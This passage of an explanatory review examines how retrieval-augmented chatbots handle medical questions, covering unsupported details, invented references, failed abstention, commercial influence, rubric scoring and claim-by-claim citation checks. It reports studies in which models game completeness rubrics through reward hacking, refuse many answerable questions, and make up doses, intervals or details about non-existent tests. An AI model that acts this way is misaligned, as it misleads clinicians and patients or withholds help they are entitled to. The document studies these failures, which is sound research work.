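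The share of individual statements that were correct fell less, by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Answers averaged about 20 statements. If each statement had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of answers would contain an error.

Some of the new errors came from numbers in the passages. GPT-4o without retrieval judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave 25 as the upper limit, although that limit did not fit the question. Another patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used this as the standard single adult dose. Their use of that dose does not show that it is the safest. A reader who checked only that the number appeared in the sources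 might accept the advice.

Retrieved passages can also change which question the model answers. One patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models described how long a person's symptoms last, but with retrieval they described the length of the flu season.

Retrieval also affected what the answers left out. Among must-have statements supported by a passage that Llama cited, retrieval raised the share included in the answer from 51% to 57%. Among those that no passage supported, the share fell from 51% to 45%. The changes for GPT-4o were in the same directions but smaller. Retrieval seems to have made the models rely more on the passages, which helped when the passages were good but otherwise led the models to omit things they could have recalled.

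In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten sets of health questions and found that retrieval usually raised scores by only one or two points. In most settings, passages from Yahoo Answers, where members of the public answer each other's questions, worked about as well as PubMed abstracts. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is how poorly the models use evidence.

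That conclusion may be too strong, because the study's main score for written answers, ROUGE-L, measures how many of an answer's words appear in the same order in a reference answer. An answer with the wrong dose can score almost as well as one with the right dose. The source had a larger effect on the multiple-choice results, where Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval, 80.9% with PubMed and 77.3% with a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies.

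### References that the search did not return

Some references in the answers matched none of the 16 passages. These references, which Kim and colleagues call self-generated, accounted for 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. The instructions allowed the models to cite outside sources, but the models' input included no text from those sources.

The team searched online for each self-generated reference and could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's or 77.2% of Llama's. These untraceable references made up about 1% of all references from GPT-4o and 29% of those from Llama, and many had invented titles, authors or journals. A reference that can be found may still not support the sentence that cites it.

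The team then compared how often statements were factual, depending on what the model had cited for them.

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Self-generated reference | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o's statements with self-generated references were nearly as likely to be true as those that cited a relevant passage. An evaluator who treated all the statements with self-generated references as errors would be wrong about 96% of the time. For Llama, the rate of false statements rose from about 6% with relevant passages to 15% with self-generated references, so the lack of retrieved support was a useful warning for that model.

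Unsupported advice from a strong model may therefore be true most of the time, at least on questions like these. But a doctor who reads 100 such statements has no source passage to help identify the four that are false, which may include a wrong dose.

The comparison is limited because GPT-4o produced only about a hundred self-generated references, and it may have cited from memory mainly for well-known facts that it was likely to get right anyway. The annotators could also accept a statement based on their own expertise. Newer models may remember more, which would make unsupported but true statements more common, but the study can't show this.

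A model's memory is far less reliable on obscure subjects. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same hard, non-medical questions. Agents that had retrieved the key evidence were right 73.8% of the time, and those that had not were right 2.2% of the time. Clinical questions range from familiar subjects, such as the well-known effects of a drug, to obscure ones, such as one hospital's testing schedule.

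### Answering when the passages are not enough

A model could respond to poor search results by stating that it found no answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave researchers a way to test whether models do this. They call retrieved text sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. For the spironolactone question, "Monitor potassium regularly" is relevant but insufficient because it contains no interval, while "Check potassium after one week" is sufficient. An outdated guideline can also be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be correct.

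Researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then tested several models on general-knowledge questions, with and without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

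Some of that fall is desirable, since the passages contained many of the answers. But the models also answered many questions when the text didn't contain enough information, and often got them wrong. The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the text supplied the one piece of information they lacked, and sometimes they picked the right one of two options by chance.

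Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident. A passage about spironolactone and potassium may also make a specific interval a more likely continuation, whether or not the passage contains one. Unless the developer adds a check, the system goes straight from retrieving text to writing an answer. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* reports that when a search finds none of the needed passages, the model makes up a plausible answer from whatever came back. Developers have a reason to allow such answers, because a system that always abstained when the text was insufficient would also lose the correct ones.

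Later studies found the same problem in newer models. According to *AbstentionBench* (2025), two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on answerable questions after altering the question or the text, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. The best score for correct refusals was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so these scores understate how often models refused. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time in the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

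Small models can abstain when the format makes it easy. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, had three models fill in a form that required a choice between "answer" and "abstain", and told them to abstain if the text was insufficient. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. When he instead replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one, such as another singer's name, the models answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong answer from the passage.

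The instruction was to check whether the text was sufficient, and the altered passage was sufficient. Setiawan's models had at most 8 billion parameters, so his rates don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. But any system that checks only whether its sources contain an answer could have the same weakness.

Fewer studies have tested abstention in medicine. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed context from medical multiple-choice questions and gave models the option to abstain. This option usually increased the models' measured uncertainty, but some larger models, including GPT-4.1, were exceptions.

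### Pages that support bad advice

Misleading pages also exist outside researchers' experiments. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cell treatments for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Their 540 queries, run from five cities, returned 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, compared with 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The share of commercial links was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

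According to Snyder, many of these businesses make unsupported claims about what their treatments can do. If a chatbot repeats a clinic's claim and links to the clinic, both the retrieved passage and the cited source support the advice, so even a perfect citation checker would pass it. The advice would probably fail a comparison with a published guideline.

The researchers counted types of links rather than wrong answers, and a chatbot may link to a clinic while warning against its treatment. They also chose a subject with many commercial clinics, so the 23.4% figure cannot be applied to questions about potassium. The figures varied widely between chatbots, which suggests that the developer's choice of search system and sources strongly affects the results.

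Some pages probably ranked well because clinics had written them for search engines. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

Commercial text can change which drug a chatbot recommends. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An advertisement on a retrieved page would also reach the model's input, although the one in this test was not a search result.

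### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies for the failures they had measured. The first, evidence filtering, uses a second model to remove passages it classifies as irrelevant. Without special training, GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The team then trained Llama on 3,200 of the experts' judgements. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant.

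In the second remedy, query reformulation, the model first reasons through the question from memory, and the software then searches with that draft answer instead of the original question. A draft can drop distracting details from a long case history or add medical terms that a patient left out. On one set of exam questions, the share of passages that the team's own filter classified as relevant rose from 13% to 32%.

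The table shows the largest gain from combining the two remedies, in percentage points of accuracy compared with no retrieval at all.

| Multiple-choice test | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +9.0 | No improvement |
| MMLU, medical subjects | +6.2 | No improvement |
| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | +1.1 (not significant) | No improvement |
| MedMCQA | +12.0 | +3.4 |
| MedXpertQA | +8.2 | +6.6 |

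These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results across several numbers of retrieved passages. The remedies also account for only part of Llama's 12-point gain on MedMCQA, since ordinary retrieval with 32 passages already provided 9.2 of those points. On MedQA, however, ordinary retrieval with 16 passages slightly lowered accuracy, and adding the two remedies produced the 9-point gain. GPT-4o improved only on the two tests where it had scored lowest from memory.

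All these gains are in choosing the right exam answer, and the team did not test whether the remedies made written claims better supported. Reformulation could sometimes make claims less well supported, because if the draft contains a wrong interval from memory, the search may find pages that repeat it.

*Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) measured support more directly, in a system that organises guideline content before retrieving it. On 440 questions, 72.1% of claims were unsupported without retrieval, and 28.8% were still unsupported with the full system. Conflicts with the guideline evidence became rare, falling from 16.3% to 2.7% on a subset of 301 questions.

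Developers can also add a check before the answer reaches the user. Joren and colleagues scored each answer using the model's stated confidence and whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, then withheld answers that scored below a threshold. The share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10% among those the model still gave. A developer could set a stricter threshold for medical questions.

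Setiawan instead compared the model's answer from the passages with its answer from memory, and withheld the passage-based answer if the two conflicted. With misleading passages, the share of questions answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the check also discarded many correct answers. In medicine, the check could block an update that the doctor needs. When GPT-4 had the 2015 hepatitis B guideline in memory and was given the 2024 edition, a conflict between the two was a sign that retrieval had worked.

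## Why monitoring and treatment questions invite unsupported detail

Better retrieval helps only if the answer exists in writing. A doctor following up a patient on a new drug needs to know which test to order, when to repeat it, which result should cause concern and what to do then. The answer to a treatment question needs to include a drug, a dose and often a duration. Guidelines frequently omit at least one of these details, so a chatbot that gives a complete answer has to get the missing part from outside the guidelines.

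Koschemann, Warkentin and colleagues (2025), in *Flying blind?*, measured how often this happens with monitoring. They searched German, NICE and European guidelines on ten common chronic diseases, including type 2 diabetes, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Six guidelines, all from European societies, had no recommendations on monitoring. The other 23 had 2,544 recommendations, of which 163 concerned monitoring. Two assessors graded how detailed each monitoring recommendation was. For example, "Monitor side effects" counted as low detail on what to measure, "Monitor liver function" as moderate and "Monitor liver transaminases", which names specific enzymes, as high.

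| Part of the recommendation | Low detail | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | 41 (25%) | 32 (20%) | 90 (55%) |
| How often | 56 (34%) | 45 (28%) | 62 (38%) |
| What to do about the result | 138 (85%) | 12 (7%) | 13 (8%) |

These guidelines give the least coverage to what a doctor should do in response to a test result. A chatbot that tells a doctor to stop a drug above a certain potassium level is answering that part of the question. Some of the missing detail may appear elsewhere in the same guideline, because the assessors graded each recommendation separately. Only 11 of the 163 recommendations purely advised against doing something, so a chatbot will rarely find text to support the advice that a test is unnecessary, even when that is the best answer.

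### Firm wording and weak evidence

Koschemann and colleagues found no identifiable primary evidence for 87 of the 163 recommendations. (Their abstract gives 87 as the number with a reported level of evidence, but the results and discussion give it as the number without.) Most ratings for the rest used GRADE, which runs from very low to high, and the most common rating was very low. Among the recommendations without direct evidence, 59 were still worded firmly, as things doctors "should" do.

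Other specialties show a similar mismatch. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of their recommendations, 48.9% were in the strongest class, but only 14.1% had the best level of evidence, and 46.0% had the lowest, which includes expert opinion. In the 2019 bariatric guideline, about one statement in eight is Grade A. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* found several guidelines with no top-level evidence, including a 2025 guideline on donor lungs with 35 recommendations. That review had already excluded seven guidelines because they relied on expert opinion.

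Evidence on testing intervals is especially hard to produce. Elwenspoek, O'Donnell and colleagues (2025), in *PD49 Developing Evidence-Based Optimal Testing Strategies To Monitor Long-Term Conditions*, explain that the benefits and harms of a test depend on what doctors do about the result. A trial of monthly against yearly potassium tests would also have to settle how doctors respond to a high reading. Monitoring accounts for around half of all testing in UK primary care, yet there is little robust evidence on which tests to do or how often, according to Elwenspoek, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *How much evidence is needed before additional testing is incentivised at scale?*

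An invented monitoring interval is hard to refute when the guideline doesn't give one. A pharmacist can show that a chatbot's drug dose is wrong if it is ten times too high. But if the chatbot recommends a blood test every four months, there may be no study that shows whether three or six months would be better.

### Blood tests after a new blood pressure drug

Suppose a doctor prescribes an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, and asks a chatbot about follow-up. In this invented example, the relevant guideline's whole recommendation is "Check kidney function and potassium after starting treatment, and regularly thereafter." The chatbot answers that the guideline recommends testing creatinine and potassium after one to two weeks and then every six months, and stopping the drug if potassium exceeds 6.0 mmol/L.

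| Part of the answer | What the guideline fixes | What the chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Kidney function and potassium | Creatinine as the measure of kidney function |
| First repeat | "After starting treatment" | One to two weeks |
| Later repeats | "Regularly" | Every six months |
| Threshold | Nothing | 6.0 mmol/L |
| Next action | Nothing | Stop the drug |

The first addition is minor, because laboratories routinely use creatinine to assess the kidneys. The doctor would act on the other four. They may be sound, and another guideline may contain them all, but the guideline named in the answer contains none of them. If that guideline gives its recommendation a strong grade and the chatbot repeats the grade, the grade will seem to apply to the six months and the 6.0 as well.

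An answer based only on the text would be that the guideline recommends both tests but gives no interval, threshold or action. That would be accurate, but the doctor would still have to choose a date for the blood test.

### Patients who don't fit one guideline

The best date also depends on facts that the doctor may not have typed, such as the patient's kidney function before treatment and the other drugs they take. The chatbot can ask for these facts, give separate advice for different patients, or assume an average patient. Assuming an average patient produces the shortest and most definite answer, but the date may be unsupported for this patient.

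Some recent models handle missing details better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated answers from several models and from other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than the physicians who wrote answers to ask for needed context or to fit its advice to the local health system. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the physicians were replying to chat conversations, without the physical examination and medical record they could have used at work.

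Guidelines can also leave a gap for patients with several conditions, since each one that Koschemann and colleagues analysed was chosen for a single disease. One guideline may recommend yearly kidney tests for a patient's diabetes while another recommends six-monthly tests for their heart failure. A chatbot may sensibly merge these into a test every six months, but neither guideline covers the combined schedule or whether having both conditions calls for closer monitoring.

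A chatbot can also take a detail from guidance on a different disease. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* reports that GPT-5 repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, every six months for three years. Doctors use this schedule for osteoporosis, but in cancer care they typically give the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for no more than two years before reassessing. Three of the four experts judged the advice incorrect, and the fourth flagged it as a hallucination. The drug, dose and interval could all have come from a genuine source about different patients.

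National guidelines add further choices. *Comparison of diagnostic algorithms used in guidelines on nutritional anaemias in adults* included 14 guidelines from six countries on these conditions alone. Grades also differ in meaning between guidelines. The *2024 Thai guidelines on the treatment of hypertension* rate evidence from a single high-quality trial as quality B, whereas the protocol behind the bariatric guidelines would start a recommendation based on such evidence at Grade A.

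An official document may also give an interval that no guideline recommends. The UK's pay-for-performance scheme for general practices now rewards yearly lipid tests in people with type 2 diabetes. Elwenspoek, Stone and colleagues write that this yearly interval doesn't align well with current guidelines and rests on limited evidence. A chatbot could find it on a government page and present it as clinical guidance.

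### Scores that reward complete answers

Kalai and colleagues showed that ordinary grading rewards guessing over abstaining, and many health tests also reward more comprehensive answers. The best known of these tests is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader records whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

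Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify HealthBench's criteria. They found that 76.1% of the total weight rewards an answer for including something, while 22.5% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or unsupported statement a model might add.

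Developers also use rubrics in training. Mahmoud and colleagues give this formula for the reward:

reward = (points for positive criteria met + points for negative criteria avoided) / total points

Negative points count at their absolute value. The invented rubric below compares the answer "repeat potassium in two weeks" with the answer that the guideline gives no interval.

| Criterion | Points | "Two weeks" | "No interval given" |
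|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a potassium test | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| States when to repeat the test | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms of high potassium | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says that no tests are needed | −6 | 6 (avoided) | 6 (avoided) |
| Reward | | 18/18 = 1.00 | 14/18 = 0.78 |

The first answer scores higher whether or not any source supports two weeks. A rubric could reverse this by giving points for saying that the interval is missing. OpenAI reports that its physicians' feedback becomes criteria for appropriate caution as well as completeness, so hedging can earn points, but only on questions where someone included a criterion for it.

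Physicians do want fuller answers. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), 77% of the HealthBench responses were incomplete by clinicians' standards, while LLM judges given no examples called nearly all of them complete. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, against physicians' rubrics. The overviews earned 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and most of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content. These scores were almost no guide to whether an overview was supported. They had no relationship with how well it was grounded in its sources (a correlation of 0.01), and the 320 overviews without citations scored about as well as the 3,140 with them.

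Training on rubrics can make the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical rubrics, with a fairly accurate LLM judge awarding the points. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the original model. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without them they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more incorrect claims.

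The experiment doesn't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline, and larger commercial models go through many other kinds of training. However, other developers have had the same difficulty. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that rubrics favouring coverage led to long, repetitive answers during early training. In response, the team penalised wordy answers that contained little information and used separate rubrics for correctness.

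OpenAI now adjusts the HealthBench scores it reports for length. According to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The penalty is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor that tests clinicians' uses of chatbots. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 2,775 characters there, which lowered its score from 40.7 to 38.4. The adjustment discourages padding, but it is the same for supported and unsupported sentences. Adding "in two weeks" to an answer lowers its HealthBench score by about 0.07 points, probably much less than the phrase would add by meeting a criterion.

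### Wrong numbers that leave the score unchanged

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring with rubrics detects specific medical errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and, in 80.3% of their reviews, judged that the error would change diagnosis or management.

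The team used paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher, plus half the share of ties. A perfect rubric would get 1, and one no better than chance would get 0.5. For example, if the original scored higher in 30% of pairs, tied in 60% and scored lower in 10%, the result would be 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. HealthBench got 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. Ties were the most common result on both.

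HealthBench Professional averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45, so it has fewer chances to cover the altered fact. Dose and threshold errors were among the least well detected, although the reviewers agreed unanimously that some of them mattered. A rubric could catch a changed interval only if the physician who wrote it had included the correct interval as a criterion.

A search-based check did better. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, each containing an original answer and a version with an inserted error. They split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on each claim. The check isolated the error as a separate claim in 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for it in 87.5% of those pairs, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified these answers independently,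 so some of the flags may have been right.

All the inserted errors were meant to be medically wrong. A correct but unsupported interval would be even harder to penalise with a rubric, because it may satisfy a criterion that requires that interval.

### The case for filling gaps

Doctors fill gaps in guidelines too. *GP's perspectives on laboratory test use for monitoring long-term conditions* (Elwenspoek, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes UK monitoring guidelines as unclear and incomplete, which leaves general practitioners to decide for themselves. Their decisions vary widely. *Variation in laboratory testing for patients with long-term conditions* found that some practices ordered particular tests more than 27 times as often as others, even after adjusting for patients' age and sex. One such test was HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in people with chronic kidney disease.

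A chatbot can also harm patients by refusing to fill a gap in its sources. Elwenspoek, O'Donnell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence-based tests to monitor adults with type 2 diabetes mellitus* that both over- and undertesting carry risks. A patient with weak kidneys who starts an ACE inhibitor without a date for a blood test may not be tested until their potassium is dangerously high. Most of the unsafe answers in the NICE study by Lewis and colleagues left out something important, so a chatbot that withheld every detail missing from its sources could easily be less safe.

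This is a good argument for giving an interval, but not for attributing it to a guideline. A doctor who chooses two weeks knows it was a judgement and can bring the test forward for a frail patient, but someone who reads that "the guideline recommends two weeks" has less reason to reconsider. A chatbot could instead say that the guideline sets no interval and that one to two weeks is a common choice. It would still need evidence of what is common, and the wide variation between practices suggests that clinicians' habits are a poor standard.

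### Invented details in the question

Models also supply details about things that don't exist. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Six models answered every case under three experimental conditions, for 5,400 outputs. An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

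| Condition | Average of six models | GPT-4o, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66% | 53% |
| Prompt with a warning | 44% | 23% |

Without the warning, the models elaborated on a non-existent detail in 50% to about 82% of cases. Omar and colleagues found that changing the temperature setting made no significant difference. This suggests that the errors came less from random word choice than from the models' tendency to accept what the question presupposed. The warning reduced the average rate considerably, but it remained above 40%.

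These figures don't show how often a chatbot invents an interval for a real test. Doctors rarely ask about imaginary tests, and *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the prompts as unlike real-world use because they contain deliberate misstatements of fact. A model that questioned every unfamiliar term would score perfectly on such an evaluation but be of little use. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) addresses this weakness in laboratory evaluations by testing both altered and unaltered versions of the same data, which reveals unfounded objections as well as missed errors.

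Researchers have since run planted-detail tests on more models and with more realistic material. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study of nine models that used more than a million prompts. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added. The models could still repeat the false claims, particularly when those claims were written in familiar clinical language. The altered summaries are closer to the problem with monitoring advice, because a false follow-up instruction in a patient's record looks much like a genuine one.

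In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They separated the errors by severity, since an invented protocol is more likely than an invented citation to lead a clinician into a harmful treatment, and a single hallucination rate counts the two equally.

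### How often models abstain

Medical tests of abstention suggest that models seldom abstain reliably. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, the open model Qwen3-14B could decline to answer multiple-choice questions, and it did so on 22% of the original questions and 28% of the altered ones. When the prompt included worked examples, these rates fell to 1% and 10%. Some of the extra answers were correct, since accuracy on the original questions rose from 37% to 62%.

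When given no examples, the smaller Qwen3-4B abstained on 9% of the original questions and 13% of the altered ones. Both are small models, and an exam with fixed options is very different from a request for advice. A chatbot answering freely has more ways to express doubt. It could confidently recommend a potassium test, say that the guideline gives no interval, and still suggest a date. An evaluation that counts only full refusals would give it no credit for saying that the guideline gives no interval.

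## Checking each claim against the source it cites

An evaluator who marks a whole answer at once can't separate a well-supported potassium test from an unsupported date for repeating it. Checking the answer claim by claim can. The usual method has five steps, which people or software can carry out:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer.
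3. Fetch the text of each source that the answer cites.
4. Decide whether that text supports each claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The second step prevents false matches by adding any missing drug or patient group to the claim. A checker can't verify "Avoid it if kidney function is poor" until "it" is replaced with the drug's name. A claim that doesn't name its drug or patient group, such as "give 100 mg twice a day", could match a passage about a different treatment.

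A cited source is quick to fetch when the citation is a link or a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of medical papers. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), software can look up a PubMed identifier in under ten seconds, while a person needs about two to five minutes to find and check a reference that gives only an author and a year. Web pages can also change between the answer and the check. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, reviewers judged each page as it appeared when they opened it, so an edit made after the chatbot answered could have changed the verdict.

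### One answer, four scores

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how to treat a woman's bladder infection, and it answers, "Give nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days. Avoid it if kidney function is poor." The page it cites recommends the drug at that dose and includes the kidney warning but gives no duration, so "for five days" is unsupported.

| How the checker splits the answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
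|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| By sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Drug with dose; duration; warning | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Drug; amount; frequency; duration; warning | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The answer and the page are the same in every row. Half credit for partly supported claims would raise the second score to 75%. Sentence length similarly affects comparisons between models. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checked claims against quotations, found that longer claims were less often fully supported, so a model that puts several details in each sentence is at a disadvantage if the checker splits answers only by sentence.

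Most studies report one or both of these measures:

share of supported statements = supported statements / all statements

share of fully supported answers = answers with every statement supported / all answers

The second measure doesn't depend on how finely the checker splits the text, provided no detail gets lost and the verdicts are consistent. The nitrofurantoin answer fails in all four rows. But the measure penalizes long answers, because a single unsupported date fails an answer with nineteen supported statements.

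### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, automated the five steps in a system called SourceCheckup. They evaluated seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

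The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail for an earlier round with five models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a web page. A third of the pages came from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, a third from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a third from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks medical questions. The researchers told each model to answer in two or three sentences and to cite its sources with links.

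GPT-4 then split the answers into statements. A doctor checked 330 of these against the original answers and found them all there, but also found six statements that GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore remarks about a response's limitations. If a chatbot admitted that it had found no recommended interval, this step could therefore remove the admission, and the chatbot would get no credit for it.

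Next, software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 judged whether they supported the statements. Its judgments agreed with the doctors' consensus on 88% of a sample. Wu and colleagues had every statement checked against every page because they often couldn't tell which link belonged to which statement. Six statements and two links, for example, required twelve checks. A statement counted as supported if any one page supported it. A statement could therefore pass even if its citation was placed after the wrong sentence, but it would fail if its evidence was divided between two pages.

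| Model in the 2024 preprint | Working links | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links in GPT-4's answers, but nearly a third of its statements still lacked support from the sources it cited. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes two of them. In one, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic devices, which send it in both directions. The dose could be right for the older monophasic device, but a reader could not confirm it from the source. In the other, GPT-4 stated that the criteria for gambling addiction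 apply equally to everyone, while the source concluded the opposite.

With web search, GPT-4's answers were fully supported for close to 80% of the questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but for only about 30% of those based on r/AskDocs. The Mayo Clinic result may be inflated, because GPT-4 wrote those questions from public pages that a search could find again. GPT-4 with search also cited the clinic's site more often than any other. Questions from patients are less likely to have a single page that answers them.

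### Why the failures must cluster

About 70% of GPT-4o's statements were supported, and slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of the answers. If each answer contained eight statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 6% of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁸ = 0.058). If half the answers contained all the unsupported statements, and all answers were equally long, about 60% of the statements in those answers would be unsupported.

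In the preprint, GPT-4 with web search averaged 6.18 statements per answer, of which 69.4% were supported. If statements failed independently, about 10% of answers would be fully supported, but Wu and colleagues found that 54% were. Part of the explanation is that more than 20% of the answers had no sources, despite the instruction to cite them, so every statement in those answers failed together.

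Suppose that exactly 20% of answers had no sources and were as long as the rest. They would account for 20 of the 30.6 percentage points of unsupported statements. In the other answers, about 87% of statements would be supported. If statements failed independently, about 33% of all answers would be fully supported. This would explain roughly half of the gap between 10% and 54%, and differences between questions probably explain some of the rest.

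Many answers have no unsupported statements and others have several, so a 30% rate of unsupported statements doesn't mean that a typical answer is 30% unsupported. A doctor who finds one unsupported dose in an answer has good reason to check the rest of it.

### Entailment classifiers and LLM judges

SourceCheckup uses an LLM as its judge. Other systems use an entailment classifier, a smaller model trained only to compare two texts. The text from the source is called the premise, and the claim is called the hypothesis. The classifier calculates three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts the hypothesis, and that it does neither (called "neutral").

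For the claim that a course of nitrofurantoin lasts five days, a good classifier should give the highest probability to "neutral" if the cited page gives no duration and to "contradiction" if it gives three days. Software usually keeps only the most probable label. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that entailment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 then both become "entailment", although the second is much weaker evidence of support.

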